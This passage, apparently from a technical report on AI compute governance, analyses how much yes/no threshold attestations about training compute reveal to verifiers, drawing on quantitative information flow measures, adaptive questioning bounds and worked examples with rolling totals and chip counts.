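The 12 months to July are the same as the 12 months to June, except that this July replaces last July. The difference between the two totals is therefore this July's compute minus last July's. Suppose the developer proves that the total to June is between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP and the total to July is between 1.3 and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. This July's compute then exceeded last July's by 0.2 to 0.4 × 10^27 FLOP. If the verifier also knows that the developer used at most 0.1 × 10^27 FLOP last July, perhaps because its data centre had only just opened, this July's figure must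 be between 0.2 and 0.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Next year, the verifier can use the same calculation to estimate the following July's compute, although the errors add up.

With only one threshold, the verifier learns less about each month. If the answer changes from "below" to "above", this month's compute was greater than that of the month that dropped out of the window. If it changes from "above" to "below", this month's compute was smaller.

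A rolling total can also reveal an upper limit that a lifetime total can't, because a lifetime total never falls back below a threshold. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^27 FLOP on a run from January to April 2027, at 0.5 × 10^27 a month, and trains nothing else. The 12-month rolling total is below a threshold of 1.2 × 10^27 at the end of February 2027, above it from March, and below it again at the end of February 2028, when the first two months of the run have dropped out. The two February windows don't overlap, and together they contain the whole run. Each total was at most 1.2 × 10^27, so the run was at most 2.4 × 10^27. If the verifier knows that this was the only run, the March answer also shows that it exceeded 1.2 × 10^27, which gives the figure to within a factor of two with no assumption about growth or speed.

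Noise added to running counts can blur such comparisons, at some cost in accuracy.

### When an adversary should act

In all of these cases, the verifier knows more at some times than at others. *Quantifying Information Flow for Dynamic Secrets* (Mardziel, Alvim and colleagues, 2014) presents a general model of an adversary who can exploit this. At each step, a rule that may involve chance or depend on earlier events sets the secret's value. The adversary then either asks another question or stops and acts on a guess. A gain function defines how much each guess is worth.

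The model measures leakage by the expected gain of the best possible adversary. Mardziel and colleagues calculate this gain by working backwards. They find the best guess at the last step for every possible series of answers, and then work out, for each earlier step, whether acting at once is worth more than waiting. The guess can be about the current secret (for example, today's compute total), a past value (the total on some earlier date), the whole history (the month-by-month record) or the rule by which the secret changes (the growth rate).

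Their main example is a drug dealer who hides a stash in one of eight places and moves it at random every four steps. The police can watch one place per step before they raid. If they have to set the date of the raid in advance, more time doesn't always help, because each move makes their earlier observations worthless. If they can decide when to raid as they go, more time never lowers their expected gain, because they can still raid as early as before.

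Waiting for the stash to move can be better than raiding immediately, even though the police lose everything they have learned. Suppose they have to raid by step 5, the stash moves at step 4, and three stakeouts have found nothing. Five places remain, so an immediate raid succeeds with probability 1/5. If the police wait, they have time for one stakeout after the move. It finds the stash with probability 1/8, and otherwise leaves seven places to guess from, so the overall chance of success is 1/8 + 7/8 × 1/7 = 1/4.

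Mardziel and colleagues also tested whether a penalty for each observation would protect the secret. If every stakeout carries a penalty of c and a raid on the wrong place carries a penalty of 1, the police can't gain more than 1 − 7c on average, however long they watch. If c is above 1/7, they do better not to watch. Below that threshold, their best strategy is still to keep watching, and they eventually find the stash. A fee for each attestation could therefore cut a verifier's profit from snooping but do little to protect the developer's secret.

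Another experiment shows that frequent changes can make a secret easier to find. Each gang moves its stash among five 24-floor buildings in its own fixed order, always keeping it on its own floor. The police see which building the stash is in only half the time, and they never see the floor. If the stash stayed put, their chance of guessing the right floor would never exceed 1 in 24. But the police found the stash sooner the more often it moved, because each move reveals part of the order, which identifies the gang and therefore the floor.

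A growing compute total is more like the gangs' stash than the dealer's because it changes in a regular way, so growth doesn't restore the developer's secrecy as a random change would. If the total stayed constant, repeating the proof at a fixed threshold would reveal nothing beyond the first answer. A rival who wanted to use the figure, for example to set its own training budget, would do best to wait until the total crossed the threshold and act soon afterwards, because uncertainty about growth makes the estimate less precise over time.

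### How often to check

A verifier checks frequently to catch a breach early. Suppose a treaty limits total training compute, and a developer whose total grows fivefold each year exceeds the limit. The table shows how far above the limit the total can be by the next check, and how many histories five years of checks allow.

| Checks | Largest excess at the first "above" | Histories in five years | Maximum leakage |
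|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.4% | 1,827 | 10.8 bits |
| Weekly | 3% | 261 | 8.0 bits |
| Monthly | 14% | 61 | 5.9 bits |
| Quarterly | 50% | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Yearly | five times the limit | 6 | 2.6 bits |

A verifier who checks often enough to catch every breach before the total is more than 14% over the threshold will also learn the total to within 14% when a breach occurs. These two margins are the same however often the verifier checks.

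But repeated checks mainly expose the figures of developers who cross the threshold. A developer who stays below a treaty limit gives the same answer every time. Those answers reveal something only to a verifier who assumes that the total is growing, and even then not much (1.6 bits from 13 answers in the running example). Frequent checks therefore make sense for a limit that nobody is supposed to pass, but they are harder to justify for a threshold that only triggers duties, such as California's 10^26 operations, because law-abiding developers will cross it in the normal course of business.

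The length of training runs also limits how long a verifier can wait between checks. If a 100-day run starts just after a quarterly check, it will be about 90% complete at the next one. A treaty body would need to check at least monthly to stop a forbidden run in progress.

Where early detection matters less, the prover can hide the crossing date by changing its answer late. Apple and Google do this for children's ages, and also restrict which ages an app may ask about. According to Apple's *Deliver age-appropriate experiences in your app*, an app that asks about a child who has just turned 13 keeps receiving the answer "12 or under" until the anniversary of the first answer. The advertising trade site PPC Land notes that this prevents an app from finding the birthday by asking repeatedly. The app learns only that the birthday fell within the past year, but the child may have to wait almost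 a year for features meant for teenagers. Apple therefore lets users request an immediate update, but a child who does so on the weekend after their birthday reveals the date to within a few days. Google updates its stored age ranges two to eight weeks after a birthday, which shortens the wait but lets an app narrow the birthday to a six-week period.

If a compute total grows fivefold each year, answers that can change only once a year would leave the verifier uncertain of the total by a factor of five. Delaying each answer by two to eight weeks would leave an uncertainty of only about 20%. The delay protects the developer only because the verifier doesn't know its length, since a verifier who knew that every answer was exactly eight weeks late could subtract eight weeks. Neither method suits a treaty limit, because any delay that hides the date of a crossing also gives a violator time before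 the answer changes.

Verifiers can make up for infrequent checks by sharing their answers, just as they can speed up a search with moving thresholds. If three agencies each check the same threshold once a quarter, but in different months, together they know the total at the crossing to within 14% instead of 50%.

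## Measuring how much one answer gives away

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures how much a system's visible output reveals about a secret input. It relaxes an older ideal called noninterference, under which the output reveals nothing about the secret. Threshold attestations can't meet that ideal, and neither can many other useful systems. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, gives the examples of a login page and an election. The login page has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection rules out one password. The election has to publish a tally that depends on every secret vote.

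Leakage is the verifier's uncertainty before the answer minus the uncertainty after it. There are several ways to measure uncertainty, and for a single yes/no question they can give values for leakage from less than half a bit to more than three bits.

### The claim as a channel

A channel is a table with a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible answer. Each entry is the probability of the column's answer if the row's secret is the true one. To keep the table manageable, we divide the running example's range of 10^25 to 10^29 FLOP into 1,000 equal steps on the logarithmic scale, each just under 1% wide, and treat each step as one possible value. All 1,000 values are equally likely. The prover shows whether the run lies above or below 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that separates the lowest 100 values from the rest.

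| Secret value | Probability of "below" | Probability of "above" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

The entries are all ones and zeros because the proof is sound. For a faulty counter, they would be fractions such as 0.9 and 0.1. In either case, each row adds up to 1.

To calculate the posterior, the verifier first multiplies each entry by the prior probability of its row, which is 1/1,000 here. The "below" column then contains 100 entries of 1/1,000, which add up to 10%, and the "above" column contains 900, which add up to 90%. These totals are the probabilities of the two answers. The verifier then divides each entry by the total of its column. After "below", each of the lowest 100 values has a probability of 1/100, and after "above", each of the other 900 has a probability of 1/900. In general, if p(x) is the prior probability of the secret x and C(x, y) is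 the table entry for x and the answer y, then

p(x given y) = p(x) × C(x, y) / p(y), where p(y) is the sum of p(x) × C(x, y) over all x.

### One question, four measures

**Shannon leakage** is the average drop in the entropy introduced earlier, H = Σ p(x) log2(1/p(x)). Entropy is roughly the average number of yes/no questions the verifier needs to find the secret. For 1,000 equally likely values, H is log2 1,000, or 9.97 bits. The answer "below" reduces it to log2 100, or 6.64 bits, and "above" reduces it to log2 900, or 9.81 bits. Weighted by the probabilities of the two answers, the remaining entropy averages 9.50 bits, so the Shannon leakage is 0.47 bits.

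**Min-entropy leakage**, which Smith proposed, assumes that the verifier has a single guess and must name the exact value. The chance of success is the largest probability in the distribution, which Smith calls its vulnerability, V. Before the answer, V is 1/1,000. Afterwards, it is 1/100 with probability 10% and 1/900 with probability 90%, which averages 2/1,000. The leakage is

log2(average V after the answer / V before it) = log2 2 = 1 bit.

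Smith proved that if the answers are exact and all secrets are equally likely, this leakage is always the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers. A yes/no question therefore leaks 1 bit wherever the threshold is. Lowering the threshold makes the guess after "below" more likely to be right but makes that answer rarer, and these effects cancel out.

**Guessing entropy** is the average number of guesses needed by a verifier who tries the values one at a time, starting with the likeliest:

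G = 1 × p1 + 2 × p2 + 3 × p3 + ...

where p1 is the largest probability, p2 the next largest, and so on. For 1,000 equally likely values, G is 500.5. The answer reduces it to 50.5 or 450.5, for an average of 410.5, so the leakage is 90 guesses. This measure suits passwords, because an attacker can test each guess by trying to log in. A verifier who wants to know a compute figure usually has no such test.

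**g-leakage** is more flexible. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, describe what the verifier wants with a gain function g(w, x), which gives the value of the guess w when the secret is x. The function can reward a guess that is close to the secret, one that gets part of it right, or one that identifies some property of it. The vulnerability becomes the expected gain from the best available guess,

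Vg = the maximum over all guesses w of Σ p(x) g(w, x),

and the leakage is again the logarithm of the average value after the answer divided by the value before it.

Suppose the verifier is a rival developer that only needs to know the compute figure to within a factor of two. The gain is 1 if the true figure lies between half and double the guess, and 0 otherwise. That window spans a factor of four, or about 150 of the 1,000 values, so the best guess has a 15% chance of success before the answer. If the answer is "below", only 100 values remain, and one guess can cover them all. If it is "above", a guess covers 150 of 900 values, or 17%. The average chance of success after the answer is 10% × 1 + 90% × 0.167 = 25%, so the g-leakage is log2(25/15), or 0.74 bits.

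| Measure | What the verifier wants to know | Before | Average after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | How many more yes/no questions will I need? | 9.97 | 9.50 | 0.47 bits |
| Min-entropy | Can I name the exact value in one guess? | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 bit |
| Guessing entropy | How many values will I have to try? | 500.5 | 410.5 | 90 guesses |
| g-leakage | Can I guess to within a factor of two? | 15% | 25% | 0.74 bits |

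All four results are correct. They differ because they describe verifiers with different aims.

### The average and the answer that actually comes

The figures in the table are averages over both possible answers. A developer needs these averages when deciding whether to permit a question, but after the question is answered, the developer wants to know how much that particular answer revealed.

Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, measure the leakage of a single answer by the secret whose probability rises the most:

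leakage of y = log2 of the largest value of p(x given y) / p(x).

The answer "below" raises the probability of each remaining value from 1/1,000 to 1/100, so it leaks log2 10, or 3.3 bits. The answer "above" leaks only log2(1,000/900), or 0.15 bits. For exact answers, the formula reduces to log2(1/p(y)), where p(y) is the probability of answer y, so rarer answers leak more. Saeidian and colleagues prove that this leakage is the most any verifier can gain from the answer, under any gain function without negative values.

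The two averages for an exact guess, 0.47 bits and 1 bit, both come from these results. Shannon leakage is the average of the bits, 10% × 3.32 + 90% × 0.15 = 0.47. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the average factor by which the probabilities rise. That average is 10% × 10 + 90% × 1.11 = 2, and log2 2 is 1 bit. A large but rare increase counts for more in min-entropy leakage because the logarithm is taken after averaging.

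Either average can hide a rare answer that reveals a great deal. Saeidian and colleagues compare two systems that each have three equally likely secrets and leak 1 bit by the min-entropy measure. One has an answer that comes up one time in six and reveals the secret completely. The other never leaves the observer more than two-thirds sure of the secret. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) likewise warns that averages can severely underestimate the risk.

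A developer can limit how much each answer leaks. In the running example, a limit of 2 bits per answer would require "yes" and "no" to each have a probability of at least 25%, so the threshold would have to lie between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP. Saeidian and colleagues also define a looser guarantee, which allows the leakage to exceed the limit with some small probability. If that probability were 10%, the threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP would also be acceptable, because its revealing answer has only a 10% probability.

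Planning only for the worst answer can be too cautious. Smith rejects a measure based on the answer that leaves the fewest guesses, because by that measure a password checker is no safer than a program that prints the password. Someone who types the right password into the checker does learn all of it, but the chance of guessing it is tiny.

When leakage is measured as the drop in entropy, the result for a single answer can be negative. Soares and colleagues discuss an example that carries over to compute. Suppose the verifier assigns a probability of 7/8 to the range from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and 1/16 to each of the next two factors of ten. The developer then proves that the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The two upper ranges are now equally likely, so the entropy has risen from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, and the measured leakage is −0.33 bits, even though the verifier has learned that its main hypothesis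 was wrong.

The one-guess measure has the same flaw, since the verifier's confidence in its best guess falls from 7/8 to 1/2. Soares and colleagues explain that these calculations use the prior both to choose the verifier's guess and to judge how well it would do. After the answer, the prior is no longer a sensible basis for judging. Their definition uses the best information now available to judge both the old guess and the new one. By that standard, the old guess had no chance of being right and the new one has a chance of 1/2, so the answer helped the verifier.

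### The argument over Shannon entropy

When Smith wrote, most researchers in the field used Shannon entropy. Smith argued that it fails to measure the danger from an attacker with one guess, and supported this with a pair of simple programs. Applied to a random 128-bit key, they work as follows:

- Program A reveals the whole key if its last three bits are all zero, and otherwise reveals only that they aren't.
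- Program B always reveals the last 17 bits of the key and nothing else.

The Shannon leakage is 16.2 bits for program A and 17 bits for program B, so B looks slightly worse. But an attacker who sees A's output learns the entire key one time in eight, while one who sees B's output has a 1 in 2^111 chance of guessing it. Min-entropy leakage reflects this difference, which is about 125 bits for A and 17 for B. Mestel explains that Shannon's measure suits communication over a channel that people use many times, where the average matters. An attacker may see only one output and needs to recover the key only once.

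Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*, objects that Smith's comparison depends on one prior, in which all keys are equally likely. The prior isn't part of the program, so Malacaria asks when one system leaks at least as much as another under every prior. For exact answers, this happens precisely when anyone who knows the first system's answer can work out the second's. The condition is the same whether one measures leakage by Shannon entropy, by the chance of success in a given number of guesses or by the expected number of guesses.

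A claim that states which power-of-ten range a run's compute falls in, for example, leaks at least as much as a claim about whether it exceeded 10^27 FLOP, because the second follows from the first. A developer can therefore replace the more detailed claim with the less detailed one without deciding which measure of leakage to use. But many pairs of claims have no such relationship. Knowing whether a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP doesn't always determine whether it exceeded 10^27, or vice versa, so which question leaks more depends on the prior. Smith's two programs also lack this relationship, so Malacaria's theorem doesn't rank them, and an analyst who knows that the keys are random still has good reason to consider program A more dangerous.

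Another argument for Shannon entropy is a proof by Nakamura, cited by Malacaria, that it is, up to a constant factor, the only measure based on probabilities that meets a short list of natural requirements. One requirement is that the amounts revealed by independent observations add up.

Smith also acknowledges that min-entropy leakage doesn't fit every threat. A program C that always reveals all but the last three bits of the key would leak 125 bits, practically the same as program A. If the attacker can try several guesses, C is worse, because eight guesses always suffice. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, A may be worse, because the attacker can see from its output whether the key is complete and do nothing when it isn't.

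In *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) accept that no single measure is right for every situation, but they show that gain functions can cover a very wide range of them. They prove that a measure corresponds to some gain function if it has no sudden jumps as the verifier's probabilities change, and if an answer never leaves the verifier worse off on average. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding what the verifier would do with the secret.

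A guess close to the true compute figure is often almost as useful as an exact one. Variance accounts for this because it is the expected squared error of the best estimate, measured here on a logarithmic scale. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) shows that variance fits into the same framework as the other measures. In the running example, a yes/no answer at a threshold of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP reduces the variance by 27% on average, and one at 10^27 reduces it by 75%, although both answers leak the same amount by the min-entropy measure.

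### Why the same number of bits can matter more or less

In this example, the rival again needs to know the compute figure to within a factor of two. Each answer halves the remaining range, so its Shannon leakage is exactly 1 bit. The last column of the table shows the expected gain for a more cautious rival, who gains 1 from a good guess, loses 1 from a bad one and can decline to guess.

| Answers so far | Remaining range (factors of ten) | Chance that the best guess is close enough | Expected gain if a bad guess costs 1 |
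|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 15% | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 30% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 100% | 1 |

The chance of success is 60% once the rival knows the factor of ten, and one more answer makes success certain. A fourth answer leaks another bit but doesn't help this rival. For the cautious rival, the first answer is useless too, because a guess with a 30% chance of success isn't worth the risk, and most of the gain comes from the third answer. Either rival needs only 3 bits of the 10-bit secret, so a developer that reveals them isn't protected by keeping the other 7 hidden.

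Part of the problem is that leakage in bits usually compares the situations before and after the answer as a ratio. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues illustrate this in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* with a program that publishes the password of one randomly chosen user out of 1,000. Each password is a random string of 10 bits. For an attacker who wants all 1,000 passwords, the chance of success rises from 2^−10,000 to 2^−9,990, which is still practically zero. For an attacker who needs only one password, from any user, it rises from about 0.1% to 100%. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so the leakage is 10 bits in both cases.

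Another option is to subtract the earlier value from the later one. This makes sense when the gain function measures money, since a rival can compare the difference with the cost of obtaining the answer. But differences can mislead too. A rise from almost nothing to 30% is usually more significant than a rise from 40% to 70%, though the difference is about the same. Alvim and colleagues tentatively suggest that leakage is significant only if both the ratio and the difference are large. By that rule, the rise from 0.1% to 0.2% in the chance of naming a run's exact value is unimportant, but the rise from 30% to 60% in the chance of a useful estimate deserves attention.

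A measured leakage of zero can be misleading if the measure doesn't fit the purpose. The same paper describes a cancer test that is positive for 90% of people with cancer and 7% of people without it, in a population where one person in 125 has cancer. The best single guess is "no cancer" whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. Yet a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%, which is enough for an insurer to act on.

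### When nobody knows the verifier's prior

A developer can rarely be sure what a verifier already believes. A state, for example, may have intelligence about the developer's chips or none. When the verifier's prior beliefs are uncertain, researchers use the capacity of a channel, the largest leakage that any prior can produce.

Under the even prior, the question at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP has a Shannon leakage of 0.47 bits. A verifier who thought the run equally likely to be above or below that threshold would learn 1 bit. No prior gives a higher average for a question with two answers, so the Shannon capacity is 1 bit. The capacity for min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column of the channel's table. For any threshold inside the range, this is log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit. For the cancer test, whose results are sometimes wrong, it is log2(0.90 + 0.93),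 or 0.87 bits.

Alvim and colleagues proved in the 2012 paper that g-leakage can't exceed this second capacity, whatever the prior, as long as the gain function has no negative values. For an exact yes/no answer, the verifier's expected gain can therefore at most double. The cases in which the answer is "below" can't contribute more than the original gain, which is the best expected gain from all cases together, because the remaining cases never contribute less than zero. The same is true of "above", so the two parts can't add up to more than twice the original gain. In the earlier examples, the chance of success stays within this limit, rising from 15% to 25%, from 15% to 30% and from 30% to 60%.

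The limit also covers secrets that the claim doesn't mention. A rival might care less about the FLOP count than about related figures, such as the developer's budget or number of chips. Mestel proves that a channel's capacity is exactly the most it can leak about any related secret, if leakage is measured by how much the channel's output improves the chance of guessing the secret in one try. An exact threshold answer can therefore at most double a rival's chance of guessing the budget, even if the developer doesn't know how the rival links budgets to compute.

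Capacity doesn't apply to a verifier who can lose from a bad guess, such as the cautious rival, whose expected gain can rise from zero to a positive amount. It also limits only the average leak over the possible answers, so the answer "below" can leak 3.3 bits in a channel with a capacity of 1 bit. A verifier who considered "below" almost impossible would learn far more from it, and no upper limit on the leak from a single answer holds for every prior.

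Capacity doesn't help a developer decide where to put a threshold, because it is 1 bit for every threshold. It is also 1 bit for the question "Is the figure exactly this value?", although Smith notes that a series of such questions finds a secret much more slowly than a series of threshold questions. To compare thresholds, the developer has to assume a prior. It can reduce the risk of relying on a bad prior by repeating the calculation for several plausible ones, such as the even prior and one concentrated just below a legal limit.

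## How leakage adds up over a series of answers

One exact yes/no answer can at most double a verifier's chance of guessing a secret figure, so n answers can multiply it by at most 2^n. The true limit is often much lower, because some combinations of answers are impossible. For example, a run that used less than 10^26 FLOP can't also have used more than 10^27.

### Counting the possible answers

Suppose a series of questions about an unchanging secret can produce N different strings of answers. Because the answers are exact, each possible value of the secret produces only one string, so the strings sort the values into N groups. A verifier who has seen the whole string knows the group and guesses its likeliest value. On average, the chance of success is the sum of the prior probabilities of these N guesses. None of them exceeds V, the probability of the likeliest value overall, so the sum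 is at most N × V. Before the questions, the chance of success was V. Therefore

min-entropy leakage ≤ log2(N × V / V) = log2 N.

If all values are equally likely, every guess has probability V and the leakage is exactly log2 N.

Three thresholds fixed in advance at 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP allow only four strings of answers: "below" three times, "above" once and then "below" twice, "above" twice and then "below", and "above" three times. A set of n fixed thresholds divides the range into n + 1 pieces, each matching one string. A verifier who chooses each threshold after seeing the last answer can always split the piece that still contains the secret, so all 2^n strings are possible. The table compares fixed and adaptive thresholds for the running example, with the fixed thresholds evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale.

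| Questions | Strings, fixed | Leakage, fixed | Upper ÷ lower limit, fixed | Strings, adaptive | Leakage, adaptive | Upper ÷ lower limit, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 bit | 100 | 2 | 1 bit | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 bits | 10 | 8 | 3 bits | 3.2 |
| 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits | 2.3 | 1,024 | 10 bits | 1.009 |

Choosing questions at random doesn't raise the limit on leakage. Mestel shows that a random plan can reveal no more than the best of the non-random plans it mixes.

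Phan, Bang and colleagues, in *Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, apply the same bound to software that leaks information through side effects such as its running time. Their example program compares a secret with a number the attacker supplies and does a different amount of work depending on which is larger. If the secret is a whole number from 1 to 6, the attacker can try 4 first, then 5 or 3 depending on the result. The two runs can produce four strings of results, which correspond to the groups {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}. The min-entropy leakage is 2 bits. The Shannon leakage is lower, at 1.92 bits, because the groups differ in size.

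Adding up the leakage of separate questions can overstate the total, because their answers overlap. Under the even prior, questions at 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 have Shannon leakages of 0.81, 1 and 0.81 bits when each is asked alone, which add up to 2.62 bits, but together they leak only 2 bits. To get the right total, a developer has to calculate each question's leakage from the posterior left by the earlier answers. In the order listed, the questions contribute 0.81, 0.69 and 0.50 bits. For a fixed list of exact questions, the simple sum is still useful as an upper limit.

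### Finding the most informative questions

A developer that expects n questions may want to know how much the best possible questioner could learn from them. In *An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, Köpf and Basin (2007) treat each question as a way of dividing the remaining possible values into groups, and each answer as identifying the group that contains the secret. A strategy, such as binary search, is then a tree with a question at each fork and a branch for each answer.

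Köpf and Basin's method compares all the trees of n questions and picks the one that leaves the least uncertainty on average. Repeating this for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a curve of the verifier's remaining uncertainty after n questions. Uncertainty can be measured as Shannon entropy, the average number of guesses needed, or the number of guesses needed for a given chance of success. Köpf and Basin calculated such curves for simulated circuits that do arithmetic with a secret key of up to eight binary digits. In one experiment, timing a single calculation didn't fully reveal the key, but timing a second, well-chosen calculation could reveal the rest. Köpf and Basin (2011) also used the model to measure how much a security protocol reveals.

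The number of trees makes this search slow. With M possible questions and two answers to each, the time needed to plan a series of n questions grows roughly as M^(2^n). The 1,000-value version of the running example has 999 possible thresholds, so three questions require about 10^24 comparisons, and ten require a number of comparisons more than 3,000 digits long. Köpf and Basin therefore suggest a greedy shortcut, which always asks the question that leaves the least uncertainty after the next answer. For ten questions, this takes around 20 billion operations, which a laptop can easily handle.

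The shortcut can miss the best plan. Suppose the four factors of ten have the uneven prior used earlier (50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%), and the verifier may ask two questions from a menu of 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28. The greedy shortcut starts with 10^26, which splits the probability in half and yields 1 bit. If the answer is "below", the factor of ten is already known and a second question adds nothing. If it is "above", the second question yields 1 more bit, so the average total is 1.5 bits. Starting with 10^27 yields only 0.81 bits at first, but the second question is then useful whatever the first answer was. The average total is 1.75 bits, enough to identify the factor of ten every time. So 10^27 is the better start for a verifier with exactly two questions, while 10^26 is better for one who has a single question or can stop as soon as the factor of ten is known.

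Boreale and Pampaloni found a faster way to calculate the best plan. It relies on a Bellman equation, a formula that breaks a series of decisions into the present decision and everything after it:

best total from n questions = the maximum, over all possible next questions, of (leakage of that question + average best total from the remaining n − 1 questions).

The average is over the possible answers, each of which leads to a new posterior. The calculation works backwards from the last question, as in Mardziel and colleagues' model of changing secrets, and gives the totals of 1.5 and 1.75 bits. It works for any continuous measure of uncertainty that answering a question cannot increase on average, including Shannon entropy, the average number of guesses, variance and the chance that a single guess is wrong.

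In its general form, the calculation still has to cover every possible history of questions and answers, and for ten questions and 999 thresholds the number of histories has 34 digits. Threshold questions allow a much shorter calculation because the values that remain after any history form one unbroken interval, and 1,000 values contain only 500,500 intervals. Finding the best next threshold for each interval, ten times over, takes fewer than two billion steps. A developer could therefore calculate its exact worst case for any prior before agreeing to a series of threshold claims.

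This wouldn't be possible for every kind of claim. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that the general problem is NP-hard when a short formula describes a huge number of possible questions, so no known method solves every case in a feasible time. Their proof uses a device that holds a one-bit secret. The questioner submits a string of zeros and ones, and the device outputs the secret if the string satisfies a logical formula, and 0 otherwise. The device can therefore leak the secret only if some string satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such a string exists is a standard NP-hard problem, so deciding whether the device leaks is equally hard. The problem is hard even with one question, one secret bit and one bit of output. This difficulty might arise under a treaty that let verifiers write their own tests as computer programs, but it would not arise under a treaty with a list of numerical thresholds.

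### What adaptive questioning saves

A verifier who can't adapt its questions to earlier answers can make up for it by asking more of them. Boreale and Pampaloni prove that if an adaptive strategy's tree contains at most h different questions and the answers are exact, then asking a fixed list of all those questions, including any that the strategy would have skipped, reveals at least as much. The order doesn't affect the final posterior. If answers contain random errors, the verifier may have to repeat each question up to as many times as the adaptive strategy has steps.

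For ten adaptive threshold questions, the tree contains 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 thresholds. A fixed list needs all of them to achieve the same precision everywhere, so adaptivity saves 1,013 questions. With a menu of three thresholds, an adaptive verifier needs two questions and a fixed list needs three, so adaptivity saves only one. Adaptivity is therefore a serious danger mainly when the verifier can choose from many thresholds.

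Asking more questions can also make up for not adapting them to earlier answers. In Boreale and Pampaloni's example, an intruder trying to find one patient among ten anonymous hospital records can ask for the patient's postcode, age and date of discharge. Asking two questions, with the second chosen based on the first answer, leaks 2.45 bits on average. Asking all three in a fixed order leaks 2.92 bits.

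### The limit on total leakage

The total leakage from a series of questions, however long, depends only on which values the permitted questions can tell apart. Boreale and Pampaloni prove this for any prior and for all the measures of uncertainty listed above. A verifier can learn at most which group of indistinguishable values contains the secret.

A fixed set of permitted thresholds limits what a series of answers can reveal, even if the verifier chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Suppose the permitted thresholds are 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28, and compare two possible values of the secret, 2 × 10^27 and 7 × 10^27. No permitted threshold lies between them, so every permitted question has the same answer for both. The verifier's first question doesn't depend on the secret, and each later question depends only on the earlier answers, so the full record of questions and answers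 is the same for both values. The record therefore can't change how likely one value is relative to the other.

At least one permitted threshold separates any two values in different bins, such as 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28. A verifier who has asked all three questions therefore knows which bin the value is in and can learn nothing from further questions. The three thresholds create four bins, so under the even prior the total leakage is 2 bits, even if many verifiers repeat every question and pool their answers.

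The number of bins, K, determines the capacity. Measured in Shannon entropy, the capacity is log2 K bits. Measured as the increase in the verifier's chance of guessing the secret in one try, it is 1 − 1/K, or 75 percentage points with four bins. The verifier gains the full 75 points when it already knows that the secret is one of four equally likely values, one in each bin, and the answers identify the right one.

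The theorem allows a verifier to know a lot about where in the bin the secret lies. The verifier in the earlier example suspects that a developer stayed just under California's line. It puts half its probability between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and spreads the other half evenly over the whole range. Before any answers, it gives that narrow interval a probability of 51%, which rises to 82% once the answers show that the run was below 10^26. The odds between this interval and the rest of the bin stay at about 4.5 to 1, because the answers have only removed the other bins.

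The result also requires the secret value to stay fixed, since a growing total eventually crosses a threshold, which reveals more than the bin. The answers must also be equally reliable throughout each bin. Suppose a faulty counter wrongly answers "below 10^27" 10% of the time for a run of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, but only 1% of the time for a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A verifier who asks many times and counts the errors can tell these two runs apart, even though they are in the same bin. Boreale and Pampaloni show that with enough repetition, a verifier can fully exploit any such difference.

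### Claims about related figures

Questions about other figures can also separate values within a bin. The compute used in a training run is

number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time,

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 10^7 seconds (116 days), perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 10^7 = 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

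Suppose the developer of this run proves only that the total lies between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. To get an export licence and an energy permit, it also proves that it used between 90,000 and 110,000 chips and that the run took between 0.9 and 1.1 × 10^7 seconds. The chips' peak speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet, and utilisation in large training runs is typically 30–50%, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research institute's methods. At that utilisation, the total must be between 2.4 and 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which narrows the range from a factor of ten to a factor of 2.5.

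The same calculation can reveal any other factor. If the developer instead proves that the total is between 3 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP and keeps the number of chips secret, the verifier can divide by the remaining factors to find that there were between 55,000 and 185,000 chips. In general, the ratio of the upper to the lower limit for the unknown factor is the product of the same ratios for all the other quantities. Here the ratios are 5/3 for the total, 5/3 for utilisation and 11/9 for time, so their product is about 3.4. A developer who wants to protect the total needs to keep at least one factor well hidden, because a single loose bound is enough to keep the result imprecise.

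Epoch AI also uses a formula based on the model instead of the hardware. For the usual kind of language model, in which every parameter (adjustable number) takes part in every step,

compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training examples × number of passes through the data.

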